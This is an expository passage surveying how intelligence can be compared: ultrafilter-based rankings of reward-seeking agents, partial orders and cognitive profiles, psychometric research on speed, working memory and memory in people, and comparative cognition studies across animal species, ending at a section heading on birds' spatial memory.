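Arrow's theorem assumes a finite number of voters, but there are infinitely many possible environments. Alexander (2019), in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, uses this difference to compare agents without weighting the environments. For any two agents, each environment counts as a vote for whichever earns more reward in it, or for a tie if they earn the same. A rule then determines which groups of environments are large enough to win.

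The rule is an *ultrafilter*, a collection of winning groups of environments that has four properties. The empty group never wins. Any group that contains a winning group also wins. If two groups win, their overlap wins too. For every group, either that group or the group of all remaining environments wins.

The overlap property prevents cycles. If A beats B in one winning group and B beats C in another, then A beats C throughout the overlap, which is also a winning group. Majority voting on three tasks lacks this property, because any two tasks form a winning group, but two different pairs share only one task, which is not a winning group. With a finite number of environments, every ultrafilter lets a single environment decide every comparison, which makes that environment a dictator in Arrow's sense. Alan Kirman and Dieter Sondermann showed in 1972 that with infinitely many environments,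 there are ultrafilters without a dictator. Each of these ultrafilters ranks all the agents that Alexander considers in a single order, with ties.

Mathematicians have proved that such an ultrafilter exists, but also that it is impossible to give a concrete example of one, so nobody can use it in practice. Alexander remarks that this partly vindicates scholars who believe that intelligence can't be defined. The comparison is still useful for proving theorems, and *Representation and Invariance in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) adopts it for that reason, after attempts to prove similar results with Legg and Hutter's measure failed.

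Another problem is that under an ultrafilter without a dictator, no finite group of environments can determine the ranking. One agent could therefore beat another in every environment anyone will ever build or test and still rank below it because of the infinitely many others. Legg and Hutter's measure has nearly the opposite fault. Alexander points out that its score depends almost entirely on environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less, although almost all environments are more complex than that.

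Different ultrafilters, or different sequences of environments, can also rank the same two agents in opposite orders. Alexander sees this as an advantage, since different choices might measure different types of intelligence. That is a reasonable defence, but the framework still replaces the problem of choosing weights with that of choosing an ultrafilter. Restricting the environments to a finite list would make the choice practical, but Arrow's theorem would then apply again.

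### Partial orders, purposes and profiles

One option between a single scale and no comparison at all is a partial order. People could agree on a range of weights rather than exact ones, and rank one mind above another only if it scores higher at every weight in that range. If they agreed that urgent tasks should count for between 0.5 and 0.8 of the total, the fast copy in the earlier table would rank above the large-memory copy. With a range of 0.2 to 0.6, neither copy would rank above the other, because their order changes at 0.44. The human would rank below both copies in either case.

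Gordienko and colleagues suggest a similar approach to cycles. If majority voting gives no full ranking, they look for a model that beats every other model. If there is none, they report the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it. They tried this on 80 datasets from OpenML, a public collection used to compare machine-learning methods. They found a full ranking on 40, a single winner on another 21, and, on 18 of the remaining 19, a shortlist that excluded at least one model. For the three imagined copies and the ordinary human, the shortlist would be the three copies, because each beats the human on the three tasks that produced the cycle, but those results don't place any one copy above the others.

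Minds can also be compared for a particular purpose. Oldenburg and colleagues describe "more intelligent at task T" as an intermediate position between realism and pluralism, and the purpose can supply the weights that a general notion of intelligence doesn't. Someone choosing a mind to watch over a nuclear reactor might give urgent tasks a weight of 0.8, and the fast copy would then beat the large-memory copy by 7.8 to 4.6. Someone choosing an archivist might give them a weight of 0.1, and the large-memory copy would win by 6.7 to 3.6. Anyone can check these weights against what the job requires, so they aren't arbitrary.

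Alexander's framework also allows this. If the environments are all games of chess against different programs, the result compares agents at chess. The purpose of a comparison can also settle questions that look purely technical. In an environment that sometimes takes rewards away, one agent might keep playing while a cautious version of it stops as soon as it has earned 1 point. The cautious version avoids later losses but misses later gains, and Alexander concludes that which agent counts as more intelligent should depend on how risk-averse we are.

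A purpose can be too narrow to reveal intelligence. Alexander proves that for any agent and any single predictable environment, another agent can earn the same reward while ignoring everything that happens, by repeating the first agent's actions from a list. Block's machine, which looked up its side of a conversation, worked in much the same way. Similarly, if a reactor always failed in the same way, a timer would be enough to manage it. A purpose therefore has to include enough unfamiliar situations that a stored list wouldn't work.

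The third option is to report each mind's cognitive profile, with a separate score for each ability. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that a single number loses a lot of information when abilities are only weakly related. An employer learns more from "9 for urgent tasks and 3 for recall" than from "6 overall", which could equally describe a mind that scored 6 on both. Realists can use profiles too. Oldenburg and colleagues point out that someone might believe intelligence is one universal process and still test each ability separately, because nobody yet has a good universal measure.

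Someone still has to choose which tasks go into a profile, but a poor choice distorts a profile less than it distorts a total. Suppose the tester later adds spatial tasks, on which the fast copy scores 3 and the large-memory copy scores 6. With equal weights, the fast copy's average falls from 6 to 5 and the large-memory copy's rises from 5.5 to about 5.7, which reverses their order. Each profile gains a spatial score, but its scores for urgent tasks and recall stay the same.

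## Experiments on mental speed, memory and intelligence in people

### The general factor

A cognitive profile lists abilities separately, but in people they tend to be correlated. Someone who does well on a vocabulary test will probably do better than average at puzzles and mental arithmetic too. The psychologist Charles Spearman described this pattern in 1904 and attributed it to a *general factor*, or *g*, that affects performance on every mental test.

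Psychologists use *correlation* to measure how closely two sets of scores go together. It is 0 if high scores on one test don't tend to go with either high or low scores on the other, and 1 or −1 if one score predicts the other exactly. With a correlation of 0.3, about 60% of the people in the top half on one test are also in the top half on the other, compared with 50% by chance. The square of the correlation, here 9%, is the proportion of the variation that the two tests share.

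Robison, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *A comprehensive psychometrics of cognitive ability measures*, gave 255 students 24 tests of seven abilities, including processing speed, working memory and reasoning, and repeated all the tests two weeks later. Most of the consistent differences in scores came from stable differences between the students, not from how alert or motivated they were on a given day.

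The general factor summarizes differences between people, so it doesn't identify a cause or show whether other kinds of mind fit on the same scale. It might even arise without a single cause if abilities help one another develop, as when a child who reads well learns more mathematics from books. According to Mashburn (2023), psychologists broadly agree on how mental abilities are related but not on why people differ in them. Two prominent explanations are processing speed and the ability to control attention.

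### Reaction time and test scores

Der and Deary (2017), in *The relationship between intelligence and reaction time varies with age*, studied 2,196 people in and around Glasgow. In the simple reaction time task, people pressed a button as soon as a zero appeared. In the choice task, they pressed the button matching whichever of four digits appeared. They also took a test of verbal and numerical reasoning.

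| Age | People | Average choice reaction time | Correlation of test score with simple reaction time | Correlation of test score with choice reaction time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 714 | 539 milliseconds | −0.27 | −0.44 |
| 50 | 813 | 623 milliseconds | −0.30 | −0.47 |
| 69 | 669 | 729 milliseconds | −0.32 | −0.53 |

The correlations are negative because people with higher scores took less time, and they are stronger than usual. Der and Deary cite an earlier review of 112 samples in which the correlation averaged −0.26 and ranged from −0.65 to 0.06. Many of those samples were small, so chance probably accounts for some of the spread. Mixing ages can also exaggerate the relationship. When Der and Deary combined their three groups, the correlation for the choice task rose to −0.58, because older people were slower and scored lower.

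The reasoning test allowed ten minutes for 65 questions, or about nine seconds each. Der and Deary point out that it therefore partly measures speed, which would produce some correlation with reaction time even if speed had nothing to do with reasoning.

Without a time limit, people who score higher on intelligence tests can take longer to answer harder questions. Schirner, Deco and Ritter (2023), in *Learning how network structure shapes decision-making for bio-inspired computing*, looked at how long 1,176 people took to answer 24 increasingly difficult pattern puzzles correctly. People with higher general-factor scores were quicker on the first eight questions but slower on the other sixteen. Lucky guesses may explain part of this, since a low scorer who gets a very hard question right may well have guessed, and guessing is quick. Still, a sped-up copy of a low scorer would be quicker on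 every question, so the high scorers must differ in something besides speed.

People's slowest responses also predict their cognitive ability better than their fastest ones. *A meta-analysis of the worst performance rule* combined data from 3,767 people and found that cognitive ability correlated at −0.18 with their fastest reaction times, −0.28 with their average ones and −0.33 with their slowest. If people differed only in speed, all of a person's times would be longer or shorter by the same factor, and the three correlations would be equal. Lapses of attention are one possible explanation, because they would lengthen some responses much more than others.

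#### Speed or efficiency

Reaction time includes the time it takes to see the digit and move a finger, as well as the time it takes to decide. To isolate the decision, psychologists use models in which a person gathers evidence until there is enough for one answer. Schubert and Frischkorn (2020), in *Neurocognitive Psychometrics of Intelligence*, report correlations of 0.60 to 0.90 between intelligence and the *drift rate*, which is how quickly the evidence moves a person towards the correct answer. These correlations are much higher than those for reaction time, and researchers have often called the drift rate a measure of processing speed.

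Weigard, Molloy and colleagues (2026), in *The diffusion model's drift rate parameter primarily reflects efficiency, rather than speed*, tested whether drift rate reflects speed, using a model in which evidence for the right answer races against evidence for the wrong one. Suppose one person gathers 3 units of evidence per second for the right answer and 1 for the wrong one, and another gathers 4 and 2. The second person is faster overall, averaging 3 units per second instead of 2, but both are equally efficient, because each gathers evidence for the right answer 2 units per second faster than for the wrong one.

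In two samples totalling more than 10,000 children and young adults, efficiency accounted for 5% to 21% of the variation in overall cognitive scores, and speed for less than 1%. Efficiency is closer to quality of thought than to speed, since it depends on picking out the evidence that matters. The result depends on the model being roughly right. The model's measure of overall speed may also partly reflect how urgently people try to answer, so it isn't a direct count of mental steps per second.

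### Speeding people up with nicotine

All of these studies compare different people. To find out whether speed causes higher scores, researchers have to change the same person's speed. Schubert, Hagemann and colleagues (2018) did this in *Faster, but not smarter* by giving 47 people nicotine through the skin. Each participant took the tests once with nicotine and once with a placebo, and neither the participants nor the experimenters knew which was which.

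In the speed test, people memorized a short list and then said whether a given item was on it. Nicotine shortened their reaction times (*p* = 0.026). It also caused an earlier onset of a brain wave linked to evaluating what one has seen (*p* = 0.010). Intelligence test scores did not change significantly (*p* = 0.078). Schubert and colleagues concluded that the results contradict theories in which greater speed causes greater intelligence. They suggested that some structural property of the brain might affect both.

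A common cause could work like a good manager who gives a restaurant quick service and good food. Speed and quality would then go together across restaurants, but making the waiters walk faster wouldn't improve the food.

The experiment is well designed, but its evidence is weaker than the title suggests. The *p*-value of 0.078 is just above the usual threshold of 0.05, and failing to detect an effect doesn't show that there is none. The statistics in the conference abstract, *Faster equals smarter*, imply that the change in test scores was about 78% as large as the change in reaction times, each measured against its own variability.

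The experiment might also have missed the effect the theory predicts. Suppose nicotine speeds people up by a fifth of a standard deviation (the usual measure of how much people differ), and that the correlation of about 0.3 between speed and intelligence is entirely due to speed's effect on intelligence. Scores should then rise by 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 standard deviations, or about 0.9 IQ points. If people's scores on two occasions correlate at 0.85, chance alone would typically move the average difference for 47 people by about 1.2 points, so an effect of 0.9 points would be very hard to detect.

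Nicotine also affects more than speed. *Nicotine and Cognition in Cognitively Normal Older Adults* describes a study in which nicotine improved performance in people who had done worst on placebo and worsened it in those who had done best, so an average could hide opposite effects. An earlier experiment, *Smoking and Raven IQ*, found that people scored higher on a hard reasoning test after smoking. But people know whether they have smoked, and regular smokers may do worse without cigarettes.

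Speed might also matter over years rather than hours. Schubert and Frischkorn cite studies that followed children and adolescents and found that nerve fibres became better insulated first, followed by gains in speed, then working memory, then reasoning. A child who thinks faster could gradually learn better methods, even if speeding up an adult's thinking for a few hours doesn't teach them any.

### Extra time as a substitute for speed

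A simpler way to imitate a faster mind is to give people more time on a written test. If nothing else in the test depends on the clock, doubling the time is equivalent to doubling their speed, except that they have longer to get tired or bored.

In 2004 Brent Bridgeman and colleagues reported such an experiment with the SAT, an American college entrance test. They removed questions from some sections but kept the time limits the same, which gave students up to about 50% more time per question. Verbal scores rose by less than 10 points and mathematics scores by less than 30, on a scale from 200 to 800. Students who scored 400 or lower gained nothing. As with the switch puzzle, extra time seems to help mainly people who already have a method that works.

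#### Speed tests and power tests

Psychologists have long distinguished *speed tests*, whose questions nearly everybody could answer given enough time, from *power tests*, whose questions get steadily harder and have no time limit. In *Process differences as a function of test modifications*, Tatel, Tidler and Ackerman (2022) explain that the earliest modern intelligence tests, by Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon, were power tests. An examiner gave them to one child at a time and stopped when the questions became too hard. In the 1910s the US Army began testing recruits in groups, which made strict time limits practical.

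In 1926 Edward Thorndike and colleagues accepted that a quicker correct answer might show greater intelligence, other things being equal. But they wanted testers to measure speed separately from the difficulty of the problems a person could solve, because a timed score mixes the two in unknown amounts. A time limit also restricts which problems a test can include. Thorndike's subjects needed six or seven minutes to multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads, so a ten-minute test could include only one such problem.

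Tatel and colleagues combined 142 studies of 26,848 people to find out how time pressure affects Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices. In this test, people choose the piece that completes a pattern, and the standard limit is 40 minutes for 36 patterns. The table shows how strongly its scores correlated with scores on other tests, before any correction for measurement error.

| Other test | More than 79 seconds per pattern, or no limit | 60 to 79 seconds | Under 60 seconds |
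|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning about unfamiliar problems | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Picturing shapes | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Quick, easy tasks that use memory | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.46 |

With less time, scores depended about as much on reasoning as before but much more on being good at quick, easy tasks, such as replacing digits with symbols from a key. The exact figures in the bottom row are uncertain because they come from only two, eight and four studies. After correcting for measurement error, Tatel and colleagues also found that scores depended much more on picturing shapes in the faster versions than in the standard ones, but the uncorrected figures hardly differ. The memory result is more convincing because it appears with or without the correction.

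Whether quick answers indicate ability also depends on the kind of question. In *Heterogenous relationships between working speed and ability*, Warne analysed response times on an online intelligence test. Fast responders tended to be more accurate on vocabulary, where people either know a word or don't, while slower responders did better on reasoning and spatial puzzles.

### Working memory and reasoning

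Working memory is more closely related to reasoning than reaction time is. In 1990 Patrick Kyllonen and Raymond Christal reported four studies of more than 2,000 US Air Force recruits. They measured working memory and reasoning with several tests each and estimated what the tests of each ability had in common, which removes much of the measurement error in any single test. The correlation between the two abilities was 0.80 to 0.90. In the paper's title, they asked whether reasoning is "little more than" working-memory capacity.

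Ackerman, Beier and Boyle (2005), in *Working Memory and Intelligence*, challenged the idea that working memory and general intelligence are nearly identical. Their meta-analysis put the correlation at about 0.48, so the two would share less than a quarter of their variation. Two other groups replied that this estimate was too low. Conway gives the revised correlations between working memory and reasoning about unfamiliar problems as 0.72 and 0.85, which correspond to about 52% and 72% shared variation.

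The disagreement is largely about method. Ackerman and colleagues averaged correlations between individual tests, and any one test also measures other things, such as familiarity with numbers. Their critics used several tests to estimate each underlying ability. That seems better for comparing the abilities themselves, but even a correlation of 0.85 leaves more than a quarter of the variation unshared.

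Time pressure might be part of the explanation. Schubert and Frischkorn cite a 2013 study by Adam Chuderski in which working memory and intelligence became almost indistinguishable when the intelligence tests had extremely tight time limits. The larger set of studies that Tatel and colleagues analysed gives little support for this. The average correlation between working memory and Raven's matrices was 0.26 with generous limits and 0.32 with tight ones.

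A high correlation also doesn't show that a larger working memory would make someone reason better. Solving a matrix puzzle requires holding several rules in mind, which is a good reason to expect some effect. But people who control their attention well may do better on both memory and reasoning tests without being able to hold more items in mind.

### Whether training working memory raises intelligence

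If working memory causes better reasoning, increasing it should raise scores on reasoning tests. In 2008 Susanne Jaeggi and colleagues reported that people scored higher on such tests after practising a task called *n-back*. In the simplest form of the task, a person sees a series of letters and says whether each one matches the letter a set number of places earlier, such as two. The task gets harder as the person improves.

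Later results are much less encouraging. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The asymmetry of working memory training transfer*, examined 55 studies with 3,492 participants. Some participants had practised *updating* tasks such as n-back, in which they constantly replace what they are holding in mind. Others had practised *span* tasks, in which they repeat back a list. Measured in standard deviations, the gains over control groups were:

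| Training | Gain on the other kind of working-memory task | Gain outside working memory |
|---|---|---|
| Updating | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Span | 0.05 | 0.01 |

Neither gain from span training was distinguishable from zero. The gain of 0.12 from updating would equal about 1.8 points on an IQ test, but that figure combines intelligence tests with measures of speed, mathematics and school achievement. Fu and colleagues say the studies of intelligence alone showed a similar pattern.

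Even that small gain may come partly from expectations. The studies had to include a control group, but that group didn't have to do anything as demanding as the training, and people who have trained for weeks may try harder on the final test. *There is No Supporting Evidence for a Far Transfer* draws on a meta-analysis of meta-analyses by Giovanni Sala and colleagues, who found that gains in other abilities were close to zero after accounting for placebo effects and unpublished results.

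*Examining Working Memory Training for Healthy Adults* found that training improved working memory itself only slightly, so these failures don't show that a larger working memory would be useless. Even an improvement on one memory task may be only a better technique for that task. Around 1980 Anders Ericsson and colleagues trained a student who could at first repeat about 7 digits. After more than 230 hours of practice he could repeat 79, mostly by treating groups of digits as running times, such as a fast mile. When they gave him letters instead, he could remember only about six.

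### Exceptional and damaged long-term memory

People with extraordinary long-term memories don't usually have extraordinary powers of reasoning. The best-known case is Solomon Shereshevsky, a Russian journalist and later a stage performer, whom the psychologist Alexander Luria studied for decades and described in *The Mind of a Mnemonist*. Shereshevsky could memorise lists of 70 or more words or numbers, and he repeated some of them 15 years later when asked without warning. He turned each item into a vivid image and often placed the images along a familiar street.

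Luria once gave Shereshevsky a table of numbers whose rows began 1 2 3 4, 2 3 4 5 and 3 4 5 6. Shereshevsky memorised it with the same effort as any other table and did not notice the pattern. He also struggled with metaphors and poetry, because each word called up an image that distracted him from the meaning. But Luria described practical problems that such images helped him solve, so his memory did not simply make him worse at thinking.

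One unusual man can't establish a general rule, but other cases are consistent with his. In 2003 Eleanor Maguire and colleagues compared ten outstanding memorisers, most of them competitors at the World Memory Championships, with ten ordinary people. The memorisers did not have exceptional intellectual ability, but nearly all of them used a technique like Shereshevsky's street. Like the student with the running times, they show that a good method can greatly improve memory.

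Damage to long-term memory can also leave reasoning intact. In 1953 a surgeon removed parts of Henry Molaison's brain to treat his epilepsy, and afterwards Molaison could hardly form any new lasting memories of facts or events. His IQ was 104 before the operation and 112 two years later. He may have scored higher only because he was having fewer seizures, but the memory loss hadn't lowered his score. He still had his earlier knowledge and could hold a question in mind long enough to answer it. An IQ test takes an hour or two, though, so it would miss much of what he had lost, such as the ability to learn a new profession.

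These cases are about long-term memory, so they support only the prediction that the large-memory copy's inability to forget might add little to its reasoning. Its ability to hold 1,000 items at once could still add a great deal, but that part of the prediction is untested because nobody has studied a person with a working memory anything like that large.

### From small differences to a thousand-fold one

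Speed has the same problem. Among the 30-year-olds in Glasgow, the average choice reaction time was 539 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of 72. Someone two standard deviations slower than average takes 683 milliseconds, only about 1.7 times as long as the 395 milliseconds for someone two standard deviations faster. The fast copy would take about half a millisecond if its body were equally fast.

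Extending the relationship that far gives absurd results. With a correlation of −0.44, each standard deviation of speed predicts a difference of 6.6 IQ points. The fast copy is about 7.5 standard deviations faster than average, so the formula puts it 49 points above the person it came from. A copy a million times faster would get almost the same score, because reaction time can't fall below zero. The formula would give the slow copy, which would take more than six days to press the button, an IQ of about minus 49 million, although it reasons exactly as the human does.

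We can work out how much the fast copy would gain on these tests without relying on a correlation. On an untimed test, it would match the human. On the Glasgow reasoning test, its ten minutes would be nearly seven subjective days, so it could finish all 65 questions, check them repeatedly, and score whatever the human would score given a week.

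## Comparisons of intelligence across animal species

Animals differ in speed, lifespan and memory far more than people do. An octopus may live for a year and a Greenland shark for centuries, and some birds remember thousands of places where they hid food. Comparing how well such different animals think is hard because an animal may fail a test without lacking the mental ability being tested. It may not have seen the puzzle properly, been hungry enough to try, or had the hands needed to solve it.

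### Why a low score is hard to interpret

The psychologist M. E. Bitterman used the term *contextual variables* for anything other than intelligence that affects a species' score. The American Scholar's *Are You Smarter Than My Cat?* gives the example of researchers who used human-sized mirrors to test whether elephants recognise their own reflections.

Researchers can't make two species equally hungry, because nobody knows what level of hunger in a fish matches a given level in a rat. Macphail (1987), in *The comparative psychology of intelligence*, describes Bitterman's alternative, *systematic variation*. If a species fails a puzzle that has a food reward, the researcher repeats the test at several levels of hunger. If it fails at every level, and another species succeeds at most of them, hunger probably doesn't explain the difference. The researcher then varies the kind of reward, the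 size of the symbols, the movement required, and so on in the same way. This takes so many experiments that researchers have rarely done it.

Experiments on rats and goldfish show how comparisons between species can go wrong. Rats that had learned to run for 256 food pellets slowed down abruptly when the reward fell to 16, and became slower than rats that had never had more than 16. Goldfish whose reward fell from 40 worms to 4 swam as fast as before. Bitterman inferred that rats, unlike goldfish, form expectations and so can be disappointed. But rats don't slow down in this way if the reward is sugar water that becomes weaker. Bitterman also later found that goldfish can learn that two sights go together, the ability he had thought they lacked.

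### The ladder and the tree

Bitterman sorted the performances of goldfish, turtles, pigeons, rats and monkeys into "fishlike" and "ratlike", and wrote of ascending a "phyletic scale". In 1969 William Hodos and C. B. G. Campbell objected that no such scale exists. The idea of one goes back to Aristotle's ladder of nature, in which every creature has a higher or lower place. Evolution produced a branching tree, and all living species are at the tips of its branches. Rats didn't descend from goldfish, and both have been evolving for the same length of time since their last common ancestor. Tests on a fish, turtle, rat and monkey therefore can't show the stages by which intelligence evolved.

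Macphail accepts this criticism but points out that it doesn't rule out comparison. Cousins in the same generation of a family can still differ in height. If one species could solve everything another could and more, he thinks it would be reasonable to call it more intelligent, however it had evolved. Ranking species this way, by dominance, doesn't require a ladder. Greenberg goes further and defends a modified ladder of levels of complexity, but a species' place on such a ladder isn't evidence of how well it would do on a test.

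### Macphail's null hypothesis

In the 1980s Macphail reviewed the experiments on vertebrates and concluded that none had demonstrated a difference in intelligence, of kind or degree, between any two non-human species. He proposed that researchers assume there are no such differences until somebody demonstrates one. He made an exception for humans, whose advantage he attributed to language.

The hypothesis is less extreme than it sounds, because by intelligence Macphail meant only general problem-solving. If a songbird and another bird did equally well on every laboratory test, he would call them equally intelligent, although only the songbird can learn a song. The hypothesis still angered many of his colleagues, two of whom called it "merely the epitaph on the head stone of comparative cognition".

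Experiments on whether pigeons understand "same" give some support to the idea that apparent differences in intelligence between species can come from how they are tested. A pigeon sees a shape and must then peck the matching one from a pair. The researcher then switches to new shapes to test whether the pigeon has learned a general rule. Monkeys passed this test and pigeons at first did not. Colombo and Scarf (2020), in *Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species?*, explain that two changes closed the gap. Pigeons had to peck the first shape 20 times before the choices appeared, which made them treat it as something to match, and they had to train with three shapes instead of two. Two shapes allow only four displays, which a pigeon can memorise one by one, while three allow twelve.

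Colombo and Scarf conclude that all non-human vertebrates can do the same kinds of things, but that researchers have to set up the conditions more carefully for some species than for others. Monkeys learned the rule from two shapes and a single response, so they needed less help to reach the same skill. On Chollet's efficiency-based definition, needing less help could itself be a difference in intelligence.

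Bastos and Taylor (2020), in *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence*, argue against Macphail more directly. Distant relatives differ more in their senses and bodies than close relatives do, so if such contextual variables explained all the differences in scores, distant relatives' scores should also differ more. But great apes, parrots and members of the crow family all pass some tests that many of their closer relatives fail.

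In one of these tests, food disappears into a container, the container passes behind several screens, and the experimenter then shows that it is empty. The animal has to work out which screen the food is behind. Apes, parrots and crows can do this, but ring doves and several species of lemur can't. The lemurs find the food if they can see it move, so bad eyesight or a lack of appetite is unlikely to explain their failure.

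This is good evidence against the strictest version of the hypothesis, though a harder test may also demand more patience. *Macphail (1987) Revisited* remarks that it may be impossible to prove Macphail wrong, because nobody can be sure that every contextual variable was right for the species. That counts against the hypothesis as much as for it. If a species keeps failing after researchers have tested all the other likely explanations, a difference in ability becomes more believable than another hidden obstacle.

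### Apes and young children

In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007), Herrmann, Call and colleagues gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. Ten tasks were about the physical world, such as following a reward as it moved or choosing a suitable tool. Six were social, such as copying a solution or following someone's gaze.

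| | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Correct on social tasks | 74% | about a third | about a third |

Herrmann and colleagues conclude that young children stand out for their social skills, which let them learn everything else from other people. If children were more intelligent in general, they should have led by a similar amount on both kinds of task.

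By these averages, children dominate chimpanzees, since the two tie on one kind of task and children do better on the other. But the chimpanzees did better on three of the ten physical tasks: following rewards that swapped places, judging combined quantities, and using a stick to reach something. So neither species dominates the other if each task counts separately. Whether one mind dominates another can depend on how finely the tester divides the tasks.

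The social result may also have depended on the experimenter being human. The children were watching a member of their own species, and they had been using language for about a year. The apes had grown up in close contact with people, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

In 2020 Simone Pika and colleagues adapted the tasks for eight hand-raised ravens. At four months old, the ravens did about as well as the adult apes on most of the physical and social tasks. Eight birds are too few to represent a species, but the result is hard to reconcile with a single ranking of species that puts apes near the top.

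### Self-control in 36 species

The largest experiment of this kind, reported in *The Evolution of Self-Control* (MacLean, Hare and colleagues, 2014), tested 567 animals of 36 species on one or both of two tasks. In the *A-not-B task*, an animal found food in container A three times, then watched a person move the food from A to container B. It then had to resist looking in A. In the *cylinder task*, an animal learned to take food from an opaque tube by reaching in at the end. The researchers then replaced the tube with a transparent one, and the animal had to go round to the end instead of bumping into the side.

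Species with larger brains tended to do better. Brain volume accounted for 43% to 60% of the variation between species in cylinder scores and combined scores, and brain size relative to body size mattered much less. At least among primates, field researchers had also more often seen the species that did well using tools or inventing new behaviour.

The link between brain size and score was much weaker for the A-not-B task, mainly because the Asian elephant had the largest brain and the lowest score. Without the elephant, the link was strong. Elephants rely heavily on smell and have fairly poor eyesight, so they may have had trouble watching a person's hands. But anyone who excludes the elephant for this reason should also ask whether the test was fair to the other 26 species that took it.

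Bastos and Taylor report that New Caledonian crows did badly on the A-not-B task at first, but did about as well as great apes after some practice at following human hands.

Results from crows also conflict with the finding about brain size. Kabadayi, Taylor and colleagues (2016), in *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation*, repeated the cylinder task with three species.

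| Species | Correct on the cylinder task | Brain volume (cubic centimetres) |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | 100% | 368 |
| Raven | 100% | 14.5 |
| Jackdaw | 97% | 5.2 |
| Gorilla | 94% | 490 |
| New Caledonian crow | 92% | 7.3 |

Jackdaws did slightly better than gorillas with a brain about 94 times smaller. One possible reason is that birds pack their neurons much more tightly than mammals do. When two species make no mistakes on a test, their perfect scores don't show which would do better on a harder one. These birds had also lived with transparent objects since they were young, whereas four of the bird species in the earlier experiment improved during the ten trials, which suggests they were still learning what a transparent wall was.

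Across the 23 species that took both tasks, the scores had a correlation of 0.53. If the scores follow a bell curve, about a third of all pairs of species should rank in opposite orders on the two tasks. This is much better agreement than chance, but it is weak support for a single ranking, especially since both tasks are supposed to measure the same ability.

The tasks may not measure the same ability. Dunbar and Shultz (2025), in *Self-control has a social role in primates, but not in other mammals*, reanalysed this experiment together with several others. Five tasks that another team had used to measure self-control in seven primate species fell into two groups. One group included the A-not-B task and waiting for a larger reward. Dunbar and Shultz think the other group, which included reaching round barriers, measures an understanding of cause and effect. Most of the correlations between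 different teams' tasks were too weak to distinguish from chance, but each used only four to seven species. To pass the usual threshold for statistical significance, a correlation has to reach about 0.67 with seven species and 0.90 with four, so the reanalysis could easily have missed a moderate relationship.

Dunbar and Shultz also conclude that only monkeys and apes have the kind of self-control that the A-not-B task measures, because no other group scored above chance. But some crows improved after watching human hands, which is a reason to doubt this conclusion.

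### Whether animals have a general factor

Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017), in *The evolution of general intelligence*, reviewed whether animals have a general factor like the one in people, and found the evidence consistent with one in rodents and primates. They warned that researchers still need to check whether this factor reflects general intelligence. Flaim and Blaisdell (2024), in *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)*, have since reported one in pigeons. Mélisande Aellen and colleagues looked for one in a fish and didn't find it.

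According to *Intra-individual variation in performance on novel variants of similar tasks influences single*, the general factor in such studies typically accounts for about 40% of the variation in scores. This sounds impressive, but a factor always accounts for something. If *n* tests all have the same correlation *r* with one another, the share is

(1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*) ÷ *n*

With five completely unrelated tests, the formula gives 20%. It gives 40% if the tests have a correlation of 0.25. In *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?*, Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues (2020) combined 555 correlations and found an average of about 0.19, which would give 35% for five tests. They regard this average as fairly weak support for general intelligence in animals.

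Even a strong general factor within each species wouldn't put different species on one scale. If crows that are good at puzzles also tend to be good at finding food, and the same is true of squirrels, we still can't say from this alone whether a crow is more intelligent than a squirrel. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* makes the related point that the factor describes a population, not how general any one individual's abilities are. In *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution*, Shuker, Barrett and colleagues (2017) reply to Burkart and colleagues that general intelligence is a statistical abstraction and so can't have evolved.

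A better test for a ranking is whether some species do well on everything. *A Modular Mind?* reanalysed results from 17 tasks given to individuals of seven primate species. Species accounted for about 17% of the variation in performance, and the kind of task accounted for about as much. Some species therefore tended to do better than others overall, but this tendency left most of the variation unexplained.

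### Short lives and flexible behaviour

A large brain uses a lot of energy and takes a long time to grow, so many biologists have argued that it benefits only animals that live long enough to use what they learn. Among mammals and birds, species with larger brains tend to live longer. Bastos and Taylor mention that long lives may also have favoured intelligence in crows and parrots by giving them more companions to deal with.

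Octopuses and cuttlefish don't fit this pattern. A common octopus lives for only a year or two, but has about 500 million neurons, more than twice as many as a rat. In 2009 Julian Finn and colleagues described octopuses in Indonesia that carried coconut shell halves along the seabed and later hid inside them. In 2021 Alexandra Schnell and colleagues found that cuttlefish, which live for about two years, would ignore a piece of prawn for up to about two minutes to get the live shrimp they preferred.

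One explanation is that the ancestors of these animals lost their protective shells, which made them easier for predators to catch. That would favour both clever ways of hiding and early breeding. Whatever the reason, an animal evidently doesn't need decades of experience to behave flexibly.

A long life does not guarantee flexible behaviour. Scientists found that one clam, an ocean quahog, was 507 years old, yet clams have only a few small clusters of nerve cells. Octopuses show a disadvantage that can come with a short life. A mother usually dies at about the time her eggs hatch, so her young can't learn anything from her and each must start again, much as each human would if nobody could write or teach.

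### Seeing quickly and thinking quickly

Researchers usually measure how fast an animal perceives by how fast a light can flicker before it looks steady to the animal. In bright light, people see flicker up to about 60 flashes per second. The figure is about 15 for leatherback turtles, 100 for pigeons, 120 for some ground squirrels and 146 for pied flycatchers, small birds that catch insects in the air. In 2013 Kevin Healy and colleagues compared 34 vertebrate species and found that small animals with a fast metabolism tend to see faster flicker.

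These differences aren't simply related to problem-solving. Pigeons see faster than people by this measure, yet they needed 20 pecks and a third shape to learn what "same" means. Fast vision helps a flycatcher catch a fly, but a turtle that eats jellyfish has little use for it.

Flicker perception is also a poor measure of how fast an animal thinks, because it depends mostly on the eye and the first stages of vision. A camera can record a thousand frames per second without thinking. The flicker evidence shows that fast seeing isn't enough to make an animal good at puzzles, but it doesn't show that fast thinking is useless to animals. Nobody has yet found a way to count an animal's steps of thought.

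### Birds that remember thousands of places

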